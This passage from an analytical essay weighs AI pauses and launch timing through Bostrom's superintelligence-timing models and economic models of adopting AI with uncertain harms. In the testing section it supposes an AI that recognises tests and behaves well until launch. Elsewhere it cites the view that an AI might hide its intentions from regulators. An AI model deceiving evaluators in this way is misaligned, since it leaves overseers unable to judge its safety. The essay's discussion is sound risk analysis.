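One reason to count future people is that many of them will exist whatever anyone decides. If a company buries waste that will poison a town in 200 years, the harm is real even though no victim has been born yet. A standard that counts only people alive today leaves out this harm. Bostrom's 2003 version includes it by counting everyone who will in fact exist, but still treats the absence of future people after an extinction as no loss. In 2026 he counts only people alive today, as one perspective among several, and leaves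 the wider group for future work.

Existing people don't all have the same interests. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may have no chance of benefiting from AI unless it comes soon, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for a safer version.

### Can a pause be reversed?

Governments could in principle lift a pause on AI development at any time, but restraint is the flexible choice only if they would actually do so, which Barnett doubts. He put the chance of legal restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date, at between 10 and 50 percent.

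Barnett's precedents include both temporary and lasting pauses. Scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research fairly quickly, and the 2014 moratorium on experiments that make viruses more dangerous also ended. Bans on human cloning have stayed, and Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium after the 2011 Fukushima accident became part of a complete phase-out. Barnett also cites the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which led to a lasting treaty in 1963. That example is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union resumed testing before the treaty and exploded the largest bomb ever in 1961.

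AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* explains why temporary bans tend to last. When a ban is due to expire, the coalition that won it still exists, while the banned industry has lost money and influence. Bostrom describes how a delay could also last if those in power are always healthy people who would personally prefer to wait a few more decades, since each new group of leaders may postpone the launch again. Barnett points out that a government that demands proof of safety may never get it, because an AI system might hide its intentions.

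Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on frontier AI development, but they write that it should not last forever (*Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys conditions under which countries could relax such an agreement. Writing exit conditions into a treaty at the start would make a permanent ban less likely, but the countries would still have to agree later that the conditions had been met.

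A long ban might also do lasting political harm. Computing gets cheaper and methods improve, so Barnett expects that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state to enforce it. *AI pause will likely backfire* warns that this could lead to permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* replies that regulation has halted individual technologies for decades without creating a dystopia. For instance, US regulators made new nuclear power stations uneconomical after the 1970s, and the rest of the economy kept growing. AI might be easier to control than it seems, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Most of this evidence covers halts of about 50 years, so it is a poor guide to 1,000-year bans. It counts against the fear of dystopia, but it also supports Barnett's view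 that a pause could last for decades. A 50-year pause would be permanent for most adults alive today, because they would die before it ended.

The other worry is that capabilities might jump suddenly after a pause, faster than researchers could check them. If companies stop training larger models while chips keep improving, they can use far more computing power once the pause ends. Barnett assumes the price of computing halves every two to three years, so after a five-year pause a company could buy three to six times as much for the same money. The capacity left unused during the pause is known as an overhang.

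AI Impacts looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a case where progress stopped and then rose very fast after it resumed, and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engines kept improving, and records rose very fast after a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963. In other cases, progress usually resumed at a similar or slower pace. A ban drives away investors and skilled workers. It would probably also slow improvement in advanced chips, because AI is a major market for them.

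*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that catching up quickly after a pause can reduce risk. In its model, a pause exposes people to the risks of the current system for longer, but a laboratory that resumes with more computing power passes through the later stages faster, so people spend less time exposed to the risks of each. A pause that starts before month 12.8 lowers total risk, and a later one raises it. The result assumes that the risk of each step rises in proportion to speed. If doubling the speed more than doubles that risk, catching up could make the pause harmful.

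A ban that never ends cannot cause a jump in AI capabilities, so the two dangers partly exclude each other. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* makes this point about any limit on computing that is stable and nobody can evade. But the danger of a jump can lead to a permanent ban, because governments that expect a jump when they lift a pause have a reason to keep extending it.

### Putting the losses into the rule

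As before, $D$ is the permanent harm from postponing precaution, and $sc$ is the unrecoverable part of precaution's cost. For AI, precaution means holding back, and $p$ is the probability that a system built now would be dangerous.

| Loss | Place in the rule | Problem with the match |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | $D$ | Nobody is left to make the second choice |
| Lasting loss of control | $D$ | People can no longer make the second choice |
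| Release of a model or dangerous knowledge | $D$ | Few; later precautions may still help |
| Deaths during the delay | $sc$ | Depends on how many AI would have prevented |
| Later growth | Mostly the recoverable part, $(1-s)c$ | People who die first never recover it |
| Other disasters during the delay | $sc$ | A chance of a loss, not a fixed cost |
| A pause that becomes permanent | None | The rule assumes that people can stop taking precautions |
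| A sudden jump after a pause | None | Precaution now makes the later danger worse |

Deaths during a pause fit the rule surprisingly well. A person who dies then loses the chance of a cure only if AI would have been safe, just as pollution-control equipment is wasted only if the pollution is harmless.

Extinction fits less well. The original rule leaves out $B$, the later benefit of precaution, because a country that has waited can still get it. After an extinction nobody can, so going ahead has no such value to set against holding back, and the rule becomes

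$$p(B+D-c)>(1-p)sc$$

Since $B$ is greater than $c$, this makes the case for holding back stronger.

A rough calculation for existing people shows that whether a pause is worthwhile depends heavily on how much AI would extend life. Suppose a one-year pause would reveal for certain whether AI is dangerous, and that people would never build it if it is. If AI is dangerous, the pause saves 8.2 billion people an average of 40 years of life each. If AI is safe, the 63 million people who die that year lose the extra life it would have given them. If they would have gained 10 years each, the pause is worthwhile when $p$, the probability that AI is dangerous, is above 0.2 percent. At 1,400 years each, the threshold rises to 21 percent. Counting future people would push both thresholds close to zero.

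The possibility of a permanent ban changes this calculation more than the year-long pause itself does. If safe AI would give everyone alive a life expectancy of 1,400 years, a 0.8 percent chance that the pause never ends would deprive existing people of as many expected years of life as the deaths during the pause would. The two losses would still be about equal if AI added only 10 years, because they shrink together.

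The rule also assumes that the information arrives whichever choice people make. But some of what they need to know about advanced AI may come only from building and testing it, so a pause that stops this work could leave them knowing little more than before.

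## How long would it be worth waiting for safer AI?

The one-year pause calculation assumed that a single year would settle whether AI is dangerous. Researchers would more likely make AI a little safer each year, while people kept dying of other causes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks how long people alive today should want to wait in that case. He treats the launch of superintelligence as one event that either succeeds or kills everyone.

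### Launching now or never

The simplest version allows only two choices, launching now and never launching. People alive today have an average of about 40 years left without superintelligence, and Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would give them 1,400. If the launch has a probability $x$ of killing everyone, it raises their life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400>40$$

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. The limit depends on how much longer people would live. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

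Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal illness and rejects the more familiar comparison to Russian roulette. But a patient can postpone an operation until surgeons improve. Someone who faces a 50 percent risk today and expects a 20 percent risk in nine years should not launch today merely because today's risk is below 97 percent.

### When to stop waiting

Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before launch and $m_1$ the rate after a successful launch. People then expect to live $1/m_0$ more years without a launch and $1/m_1$ more years after a successful one. The risk that a launch would kill everyone is $P$, and safety work lowers $P$ at the rate $g$.

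Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, which adds about $gP/m_1$ years of expected life. People also live through the year itself, which adds one more. But each person may die before the launch, at the rate $m_0$, and lose the $(1-P)/m_1$ years that it would have brought on average. People should keep waiting as long as

$$\frac{gP}{m_1}+1>\frac{m_0(1-P)}{m_1}$$

Multiplying by $m_1$ and solving for $P$ gives the risk at which they should launch:

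$$P=\frac{m_0-m_1}{g+m_0}$$

With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1400, a starting risk of 50 percent, and $g=0.1$, another year of safety work at first gains about 70 years of expected life and loses about 17, so waiting is clearly better. Once the risk has fallen to 19 percent, the gain and the loss are both about 28 years, and people should launch.

| Rate at which the risk falls ($g$) | Launch when the risk is | Wait from a starting risk of 50% |
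|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | None |
| 0.03 | 44% | 4.1 years |
| 0.08 | 23% | 9.6 years |
| 0.1 | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 0.5 | 4.6% | 4.8 years |
| 2 | 1.2% | 1.9 years |

When safety progress is very slow, another year of waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in that year, so people should accept a high risk now. In this example, they should not wait at all if the rate of progress is below about 2.4 percent a year. Faster progress makes it worth waiting for a lower risk, but the risk also reaches that level sooner. The longest wait, 9.6 years, therefore occurs at a moderate rate of about 8 percent a year.

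Bostrom derives the same rule in an appendix but measures progress by the percentage by which the risk falls over a full year. His "50 percent a year" means that the risk halves every year. That is a rate of 0.69 in the formula and gives a wait of 3.9 years instead of 4.8. For 10 percent a year, the two measures hardly differ (9.4 and 9.5 years). From a starting risk of 80 percent, he finds a wait of about 14 years whether the risk falls by 1 or 10 percent a year, and 4.6 years if it halves. For a starting risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, his table wrongly gives 14.3 years, the same as for 80 percent, when his formula gives 31.4.

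Bostrom cites a simpler model of this kind, which Binder built in 2021. In it, the only goal is to get humanity safely past the launch, and the danger of waiting is that some other catastrophe comes first. The best time to launch is when the chance of success is growing at a proportional rate equal to $h$, the rate of that background danger. If the launch risk $P$ falls at the proportional rate $g$, this happens when $P=h/(g+h)$, which is Bostrom's rule with $h$ in place of $m_0$ and $m_1$ set to zero.

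How long to wait depends heavily on which danger is counted. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year and $g$ is 0.1, Binder's rule is to launch when the risk from AI falls to 1 percent, which takes 39 years if it starts at 50 percent. An average person's yearly chance of dying is 25 times the background risk of extinction, which is why the existing people in Bostrom's analysis should launch at 19 percent.

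### Discounting, better lives and dislike of risk

Discounting lowers the acceptable risk because it adds the discount rate to the formula's denominator. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years now, and one of 40 years is worth 18. The highest acceptable risk in the launch-or-never choice therefore falls from 97 to 44 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom finds that discounting lengthens the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, discounting changes the best policy from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

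If life would also be better after a successful launch, people have more reason to hurry. With the same discount rate and a 10 percent yearly fall in risk, the wait drops to 6.7 years if life would be twice as good, and to 4.1 if it would be ten times as good. Under these assumptions, the wait never drops below 3.6 years, however much better life would be, because a failed launch would deprive people of that better life too. Discounting can also have the opposite effect here. If life would be twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, since impatient people want the better life soon.

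Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. To allow for this, Bostrom gives people a relative risk aversion of 0.26 over years of life, a figure from studies of how people value living longer. If life after launch is twice as good and the discount rate is 3 percent, this raises the optimal wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years, when the risk has fallen to 21 percent.

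He concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not radically change the picture, but the highest value he tabulates for risk aversion is 0.35. Solving his model with a value of 1 gives a wait of 13 years, and a value of 2 gives a wait of 18 years and a launch when the risk is 7.5 percent. Economists find values like these for consumption, but the values may not apply to length of life. The formula also has the odd implication, at values of 1 and above, that immediate death is infinitely bad. Still, the wait more than doubles within the range that economists use for other risks.

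The best waiting time also varies widely between people, which an average does not show. In the simple model with $g=0.1$ and a starting risk of 50 percent, someone with 10 years left should want to launch within a month, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off would favor an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

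The priority could reverse if life beyond about 70 adds little value, because the young would then have the most to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom rejects this because much of what people dislike about old age is illness, which the technology is supposed to cure. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

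### Safety work on the finished system

These models assume steady progress. Bostrom expects progress to speed up once the finished system exists, because researchers can then study the system and use it to help with their work. In his first scenario, the system exists today, and safety work lowers the risk at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. A starting risk of 50 percent falls to 26 percent in the first 1.3 years, but only to 20 percent over the next five.

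The best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent or more. Progress in reducing the risk slows at both of these points. While the risk is falling quickly, another month of work is worth the deaths that occur in the meantime, but once progress slows, it often isn't.

In another scenario, the system is five years away but the planner can make it arrive sooner. If the starting risk is 50 percent, the best policy is to get the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch 3.7 years earlier than doing neither. If the starting risk is 80 percent, the planner should not speed up at all. Bostrom sums up the general advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning fast development followed by a slower launch.

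That advice depends on his assumption that the burst of safety progress is equally large however early the system arrives. If researchers need years to prepare methods for studying the system, a rushed arrival would waste part of the burst. Most versions of the model also include the danger of launching the system but not the danger of having it in the laboratory. In one variant, the yearly death rate doubles once the system exists, for example because related AI tools make new weapons easier to build. With a starting risk of 80 percent, this shortens the best pause from 6.3 to 2.6 years. Danger from the unlaunched system itself would also weaken the case for building it early.

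### When tests bring news

The models so far involve no learning. The risk falls because the system improves, and the planner knows the schedule from the start. A planner who was learning about the risk, by contrast, could not expect the news to be good on average, as with the survey of the valley. The waits above therefore reflect the value of making AI safer, not the effect of learning whether it is safe.

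Bostrom's last model adds learning. When the system first exists, its risk may be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and the planner considers all seven equally likely, so the average is 50 percent. Safety work then lowers the true risk on the same schedule as before. Each time it has cut the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The planner updates the seven probabilities by Bayes' rule and decides whether to launch or continue.

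In the first scenario, the first test comes after about two months and the second after seven. Without test results, the average risk would be 40 percent at the first date and 32 percent at the second. The results move the planner's estimate above or below those averages.

| Results so far | Chance of these results | Average remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 60% | 24% |
| One fail | 40% | 64% |
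| Two passes | 49% | 13% |
| One pass and one fail | 31% | 45% |
| Two fails | 21% | 56% |

These are weak tests. A system with a 20 percent risk passes four times out of five, and one with a 10 percent risk passes nine times out of ten, so the two are hard to tell apart from a few results. The tests are better at exposing systems that are almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They are also rare. In this scenario, the third comes after about 20 months and the fourth after six years.

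To isolate the effect of learning, Bostrom compares this planner with one who starts with the same seven possibilities but gets no test results. The second planner must choose one pause length for all seven. Webster wanted the same comparison from climate models. The table gives the results for eight scenarios, which differ in how far away the system is and how fast safety work proceeds outside the burst.

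| Years until the system exists | Yearly progress outside the burst | Pause without tests (years) | Average pause with tests (years) | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3.90 | 5.05 | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| 0 | 10% | 6.30 | 4.23 | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.30 | 3.23 | 20.2% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.50 | 3.03 | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 1.30 | 2.05 | 15.7% | 14.8% |
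| 10 | 10% | 1.30 | 1.09 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 5% | 1.30 | 0.93 | 9.4% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.30 | 0.25 | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Testing delays the average launch in four scenarios and brings it forward in the other four. It brings the launch forward most when a planner without tests would pause every system for a long time, as in the second row, where the pause is 6.3 years. With tests, a system whose true starting risk is 1 percent launches after an average of 1.6 years, and even one at 99 percent launches after 6.1 years. People get the benefits about two years sooner, at a slightly higher average risk.

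Testing delays the launch when a planner without tests would launch fairly soon, accepting an average risk that includes some very dangerous systems. In the third row, the planner without tests launches every system after 1.3 years. With tests, a system at 1 percent launches after 1.1 years, while one at 99 percent waits 5.5 years. In the last three rows, years of earlier safety work have already made most systems fairly safe, so tests change the launch date by a few months at most.

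These averages reflect both the prospect of testing and the test results. Since a launch in the model can't be reversed, the prospect of later tests can only raise the value of waiting, as with the dam. A planner who would wait without any tests coming would therefore also wait if tests were coming, given the same date and beliefs. Testing leads to an earlier launch only when a good result has changed those beliefs. The irreversibility effect therefore holds in this model even in the scenarios where testing shortens the average pause.

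The tests raise expected utility by 3.6 percent in the first scenario and by less than half a percent in four of the eight scenarios. Bostrom says the gains are small partly because he modeled the tests as rare and insensitive, and adds that real tests could also guide later safety work. He notes that tests have value only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

A more serious problem is the assumption that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. A system that recognized a test and behaved well until after the launch would pass no matter how dangerous it was. A planner who trusted Bostrom's formula would put the risk at 13 percent after two passes, even if the true figure was above 60. Tests that could be fooled this way would be worse than no tests, because they would lead to earlier launches of dangerous systems.

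The tests also can't be run until the system is finished, so this is dependent learning, like the oil company's exploratory wells. It favors building the system but not launching it.

### Objections to counting only years of life

Haggstrom's main objection in *Full speed ahead!* is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom's own earlier work did much to establish. Haggstrom calls Bostrom's statement that he is only adopting one perspective a "deniability clause", since it lets Bostrom disown the policies readers will take from the paper. He also thinks most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. In his view, nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

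Haggstrom gives no survey evidence for his guess about what people would accept. But the question is fair, because the models count how long people live and how good their lives are, and leave out most other things they want. Jan Kulveit made a similar point in the comments on Bostrom's paper. Ordinary people also want their children to live happily and the world not to end, and they want to live in a world they understand.

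Bostrom replied that concern for children favors a later launch but concern for aging parents favors an earlier one. He said he studied the perspective because it may be part of a more plausible view, and that he would not endorse it as the whole truth. He also argued that governments already come closer to serving their current citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. Another commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. This seems right, and even a small concern for the future changes the results considerably.

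In the simple model, with a starting risk of 50 percent and $g=0.1$, launching at once gives people a life expectancy of 700 years, and the best wait, 9.5 years, gives them 899. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait about 20 years, which would cut the risk of extinction to 7 percent, compared with 19 percent after 9.5 years. Even a wait of 27 years would leave them better off than launching today.

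The 97 percent figure also drew criticism. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his model can instead stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One commenter pointed out that the launch-or-never model would therefore approve of killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, but it is arguably better than a 97 percent chance of extinction, because the survivors could have descendants.

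Bostrom answered that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that actively killing people may differ morally from letting a technology proceed, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These distinctions are reasonable, but they rely on values that the calculation leaves out. The objection also applies to the later models, though less strongly, because they use the same approach with lower risks.

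The same commenter worried that the launch might never come, because if people today should wait three years, people alive next year with the same life expectancy would choose to wait three more. They would not, because the rule is to launch when the risk falls to a fixed level, and the risk will be closer to that level by then. Endless delay would need another cause, such as leaders who always discount the next few days much more steeply than the distant future.

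### Which assumptions matter most

Increasing the 1,400-year figure, which looks like the boldest assumption in the paper, would barely change the results, though making it much smaller would change them a great deal. The table again uses $g=0.1$ and a starting risk of 50 percent.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Launch when the risk is | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 4% | 25 years |
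| 60 years | 6.7% | 20 years |
| 100 years | 12% | 14 years |
| 1,400 years | 19% | 9.5 years |
| Unlimited | 20% | 9.2 years |

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected rapid AI progress to add about 10 years to US life expectancy by 2100. If superintelligence did no more than that, the first row would apply, and people alive today should want to wait about 25 years. Bostrom's short waits therefore depend on AI nearly ending death from aging for people alive at the launch.

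They also depend on death being the worst possible outcome. One commenter feared that people who controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a failed launch were as bad as a successful one is good, the acceptable risk would halve, and the wait in the main example would rise from 9.5 to about 16 years. Bostrom, by contrast, notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment.

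Other medical progress would also lengthen the wait. If ordinary research doubled people's remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the best wait in the main example would be about 16 years. Bostrom examines an extreme version in which the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 before the launch. In his first scenario, with a starting risk of 50 percent, the pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a 3 percent discount rate, and to 14.9 years at 1.5 percent. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, but he says it is more plausible if superintelligence is decades away.

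Finally, all the models have a single planner who can choose the launch date. Bostrom says that nobody has such control, and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. The value he calculates for a 1.3-year pause assumes that the pause starts and ends on time and binds everyone.

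## What do economic models say about adopting AI while its harms are uncertain?

Bostrom's timing models concern a single launch of superintelligence. Other economic models describe AI as a useful technology that spreads gradually and may turn out to do lasting harm. In these models, how fast it should spread depends on how people learn about the harm and whether they can then stop using the technology.

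### When news comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors. Each sector can use an old technology of quality $Q_O$, which improves at the rate $g_O$, or a new one of quality $Q_N$, which improves faster, at $g_N$. The new technology has a probability $\mu$ of turning out to have very harmful uses, in which case a disaster arrives at the rate $\lambda$ per year. From then on, every sector using the new technology suffers yearly damage of $d$ times its output. A sector that is using it when the disaster strikes has a probability $\eta$ of never being able to switch back.

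In the main case, damage exceeds output, and a sector should use the new technology if

$$Q_N-Q_O>\mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(d-1)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the extra output this year. The right side is the chance that the disaster strikes this year and traps the sector, times the present value of everything the sector would then lose. The discount rate is $\rho$.

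Each year without a disaster lowers $\mu$, and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. Both changes make the rule easier to satisfy. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage satisfy it first, so the best path of adoption is gradual. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. A disaster leaves half of the sectors using the technology unable to switch back and does damage of one to five times their output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. The probability of a disaster falls to 8 percent after 20 years without one and to 3 percent after 40. These parameters give the following shares of sectors that should be using the new technology.

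| Year | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The faster technology starts earlier but takes about 16 years longer to reach every sector. A sector with damage of twice its output shows why. By year 30, the slower technology is 20 percent better than the old one, and the expected loss from using it equals 18 percent of the old output, so the sector should adopt it. The faster technology is 72 percent better by then, but the expected loss is 120 percent of the old output, so the sector should keep waiting.

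The loss is so large because the damage grows along with the technology and never ends. If people discount at 4 percent a year, permanent damage that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6 percent a year has a present value of 71. At 3.8 percent growth, the present value is 500, while the gain from adopting a year earlier increases far less.

This result depends on the damage being large and permanent. Acemoglu and Lensman show that if damage is smaller than output, faster growth justifies faster adoption. In their example, faster growth also justifies faster adoption if a trapped sector can get out after 20 years, since damage of 1 a year is worth about 17 with the slower technology and 20 with the faster one. The case for adopting a fast-improving technology slowly is therefore strongest for harms that can never be undone.

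In this model, private firms adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage. In one version of the example, a firm counts only the square root of the damage, so it treats damage of four times output as if it were only twice output. Every sector then uses the slower technology by about year 31 instead of year 43. A tax can correct this, but if the rate must be the same for every sector, it can't change the order in which sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest it may be better to temporarily ban the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm.

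They describe gradual adoption as a way to gain time for learning. But the only disaster probability in the adoption rule is today's. Any sector can return to the old technology until the disaster strikes, so adopting now doesn't commit it to the new one. A planner who expects better estimates next year should therefore adopt in the same sectors today as one who expects no new information, which means that learning has no effect on the first choice in Webster's sense.

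### When only use brings the news

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the disaster at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much the conclusions depend on this assumption. In his two-period model, AI brings a benefit of $b$ per unit of adoption and, with probability $\mu$, damage of $d$, which is larger than $b$. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it.

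If people can reverse adoption, they should adopt fully at first when

$$\mu<\frac{(1+\beta)\,b}{d+\beta b}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on the second period. Without learning, the cutoff is only $b/d$. With $b=1$, $d=4$ and $\beta=0.9$, learning raises the cutoff from 25 to 39 percent. Between these two values, AI isn't worth adopting for its own sake, but people should try it for one period to find out whether it is safe.

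The table compares this case with two others, using the same numbers. Gans's draft contains misprints in the cutoff and the formula for irreversible adoption, so the figures come from solving his model directly.

| Probability that AI is harmful | No news coming | Use reveals harm, reversible adoption | Use reveals harm, irreversible adoption | Time reveals harm half the time, irreversible adoption |
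|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When adoption is irreversible and people learn about the harms as time passes, someone who would otherwise adopt at once should wait, as with the dam. Gans reads Acemoglu and Lensman's result this way, although in their model adoption becomes irreversible only when the disaster happens. When people can learn about the harms only through use, they learn nothing by waiting, and someone who would otherwise never adopt may have reason to start. If adoption is also irreversible, more use makes people more likely to discover the harm but leaves more of them stuck with it, so it is often best to adopt only partially at first.

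The argument for early adoption works only for harms that people notice in time and can act on. One such harm might be that students stop learning because a chatbot does their homework. The argument doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to use the information.

### Testing first and moving the limit

People may also learn about harms from use on a very small scale. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, consider a regulator who can require a trial before release. Developers and the regulator disagree about the risk, and the regulator can't observe what developers believe, so a tax on expected harm doesn't lead every developer to the right decision. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a trial, then release or withdraw the system after any trial. If a small trial is enough to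 expose the harm, Gans's reason for adopting widely no longer applies. Gans doubts that a small trial would always be enough, since some harms depend on how large numbers of people change their behavior.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that can expand its use of a technology but never reduce it, and that learns both by expanding and by waiting. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it cares relatively less about harm or more about success than society does. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that gives society the best worst-case result across everything the firm might know or want.

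The regulator does best to cap the technology's scale and adjust the cap as public information arrives. It sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the firm with only its own information. A firm that expands more slowly than the cap allows must have a good reason, such as private evidence of danger or an expectation that useful evidence will arrive soon. Because the firm is keener to expand than society is, a delay that makes sense to the firm is also good for society. The regulator therefore only needs to stop the firm from expanding too fast. This is also the only such rule that the regulator would never later want to change, at least if the technology has a finite number of possible levels.

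The result shows which type of rule is best, but the right speed of adoption still depends on how much people would learn by waiting and how much by expanding use.

### Growth against extinction

In Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises growth to $g$ but brings a chance $h$ of extinction for every year of use. Let $v(c)$ be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, for someone who consumes $c$. Another year of use costs $h\,v(c)$ in expected life and gains $g$ in consumption, so people should stop when

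$$v(c)=\frac{g}{h}$$

A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, and average yearly consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio of the two, $v$, is about 6 today. In Jones's model, if AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent extinction risk each year, people should use it until $v$ reaches 10. Jones tries risk levels of 1 and 2 percent, both made up for illustration.

With logarithmic utility, $v$ rises very slowly, with the logarithm of consumption. It reaches 10 only when people are 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and brings a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a relative risk aversion of 2, extra consumption matters much less to people who are already rich, and $v$ reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57 percent. That takes four and a half years and brings a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the risk is 2 percent a year, $g/h$ is only 5, and people should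 never start, even with logarithmic utility.

In a second version, the whole extinction risk comes at the moment people adopt AI. The table gives the highest risk they should accept. "Longer lives" means that AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
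|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption hardly changes how much extinction risk is worth accepting, because utility has an upper limit that rich people are already close to. Longer lives change it a great deal, because a year of life gained from medicine offsets a year lost to extinction, however rich someone is. At Jones's discount rate, halving the death rate makes the future worth a third more, which by itself justifies a 25 percent risk of extinction.

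Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI extends life. With infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, discounting the future very little lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't extend life, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if it does. However, Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and much of the gain comes from additional people. In a simpler example with a stable population, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

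In Jones's model, people know the risk from the start and can't reduce it by waiting or doing safety research, as he acknowledges. But learning about the risk could matter a great deal. With logarithmic utility, people should use AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1 percent and not at all if it is 2 percent. If they thought the two equally likely and had to decide today, they should use it for about seven and a half years, which is too short if the risk is 1 percent and too long if it is 2 percent. The prospect of learning the true risk could favor either delaying or starting, depending on whether people would learn it by waiting or by using AI, the question Gans raises.

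Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* includes the option of a pause for safety work. A correction in August 2025 fixed an error in the code, and in the corrected results some pause is best in certain cases.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study a wider range of outcomes, including extinction some time after AI has taken over. They find that if nobody can reduce the extinction risk to zero, society may do better not to build the technology at all. As in Jones's model, this conclusion can reverse if utility has no upper limit. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people.

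### Is standing still safe?

In Jones's first model, people who don't use AI face no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, reject this assumption because some dangerous technologies already exist. To use invented numbers, if today's technologies carried an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year until people reached a safer stage 50 years from now, the total risk would be about 5 percent. If progress were twice as fast, people would reach the safer stage in 25 years and face about half that risk. Progress also makes people richer, and richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of progress with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may well be high.

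The example changes if each new invention brings a fixed risk, because going faster then doesn't change the total risk from those inventions. The 2024 version of the paper states that acceleration typically raises the risk only if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration is dangerous in itself. The second exception may be the important one for AI, since many people who want to slow down think haste is the main danger.

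### How much to spend on safety

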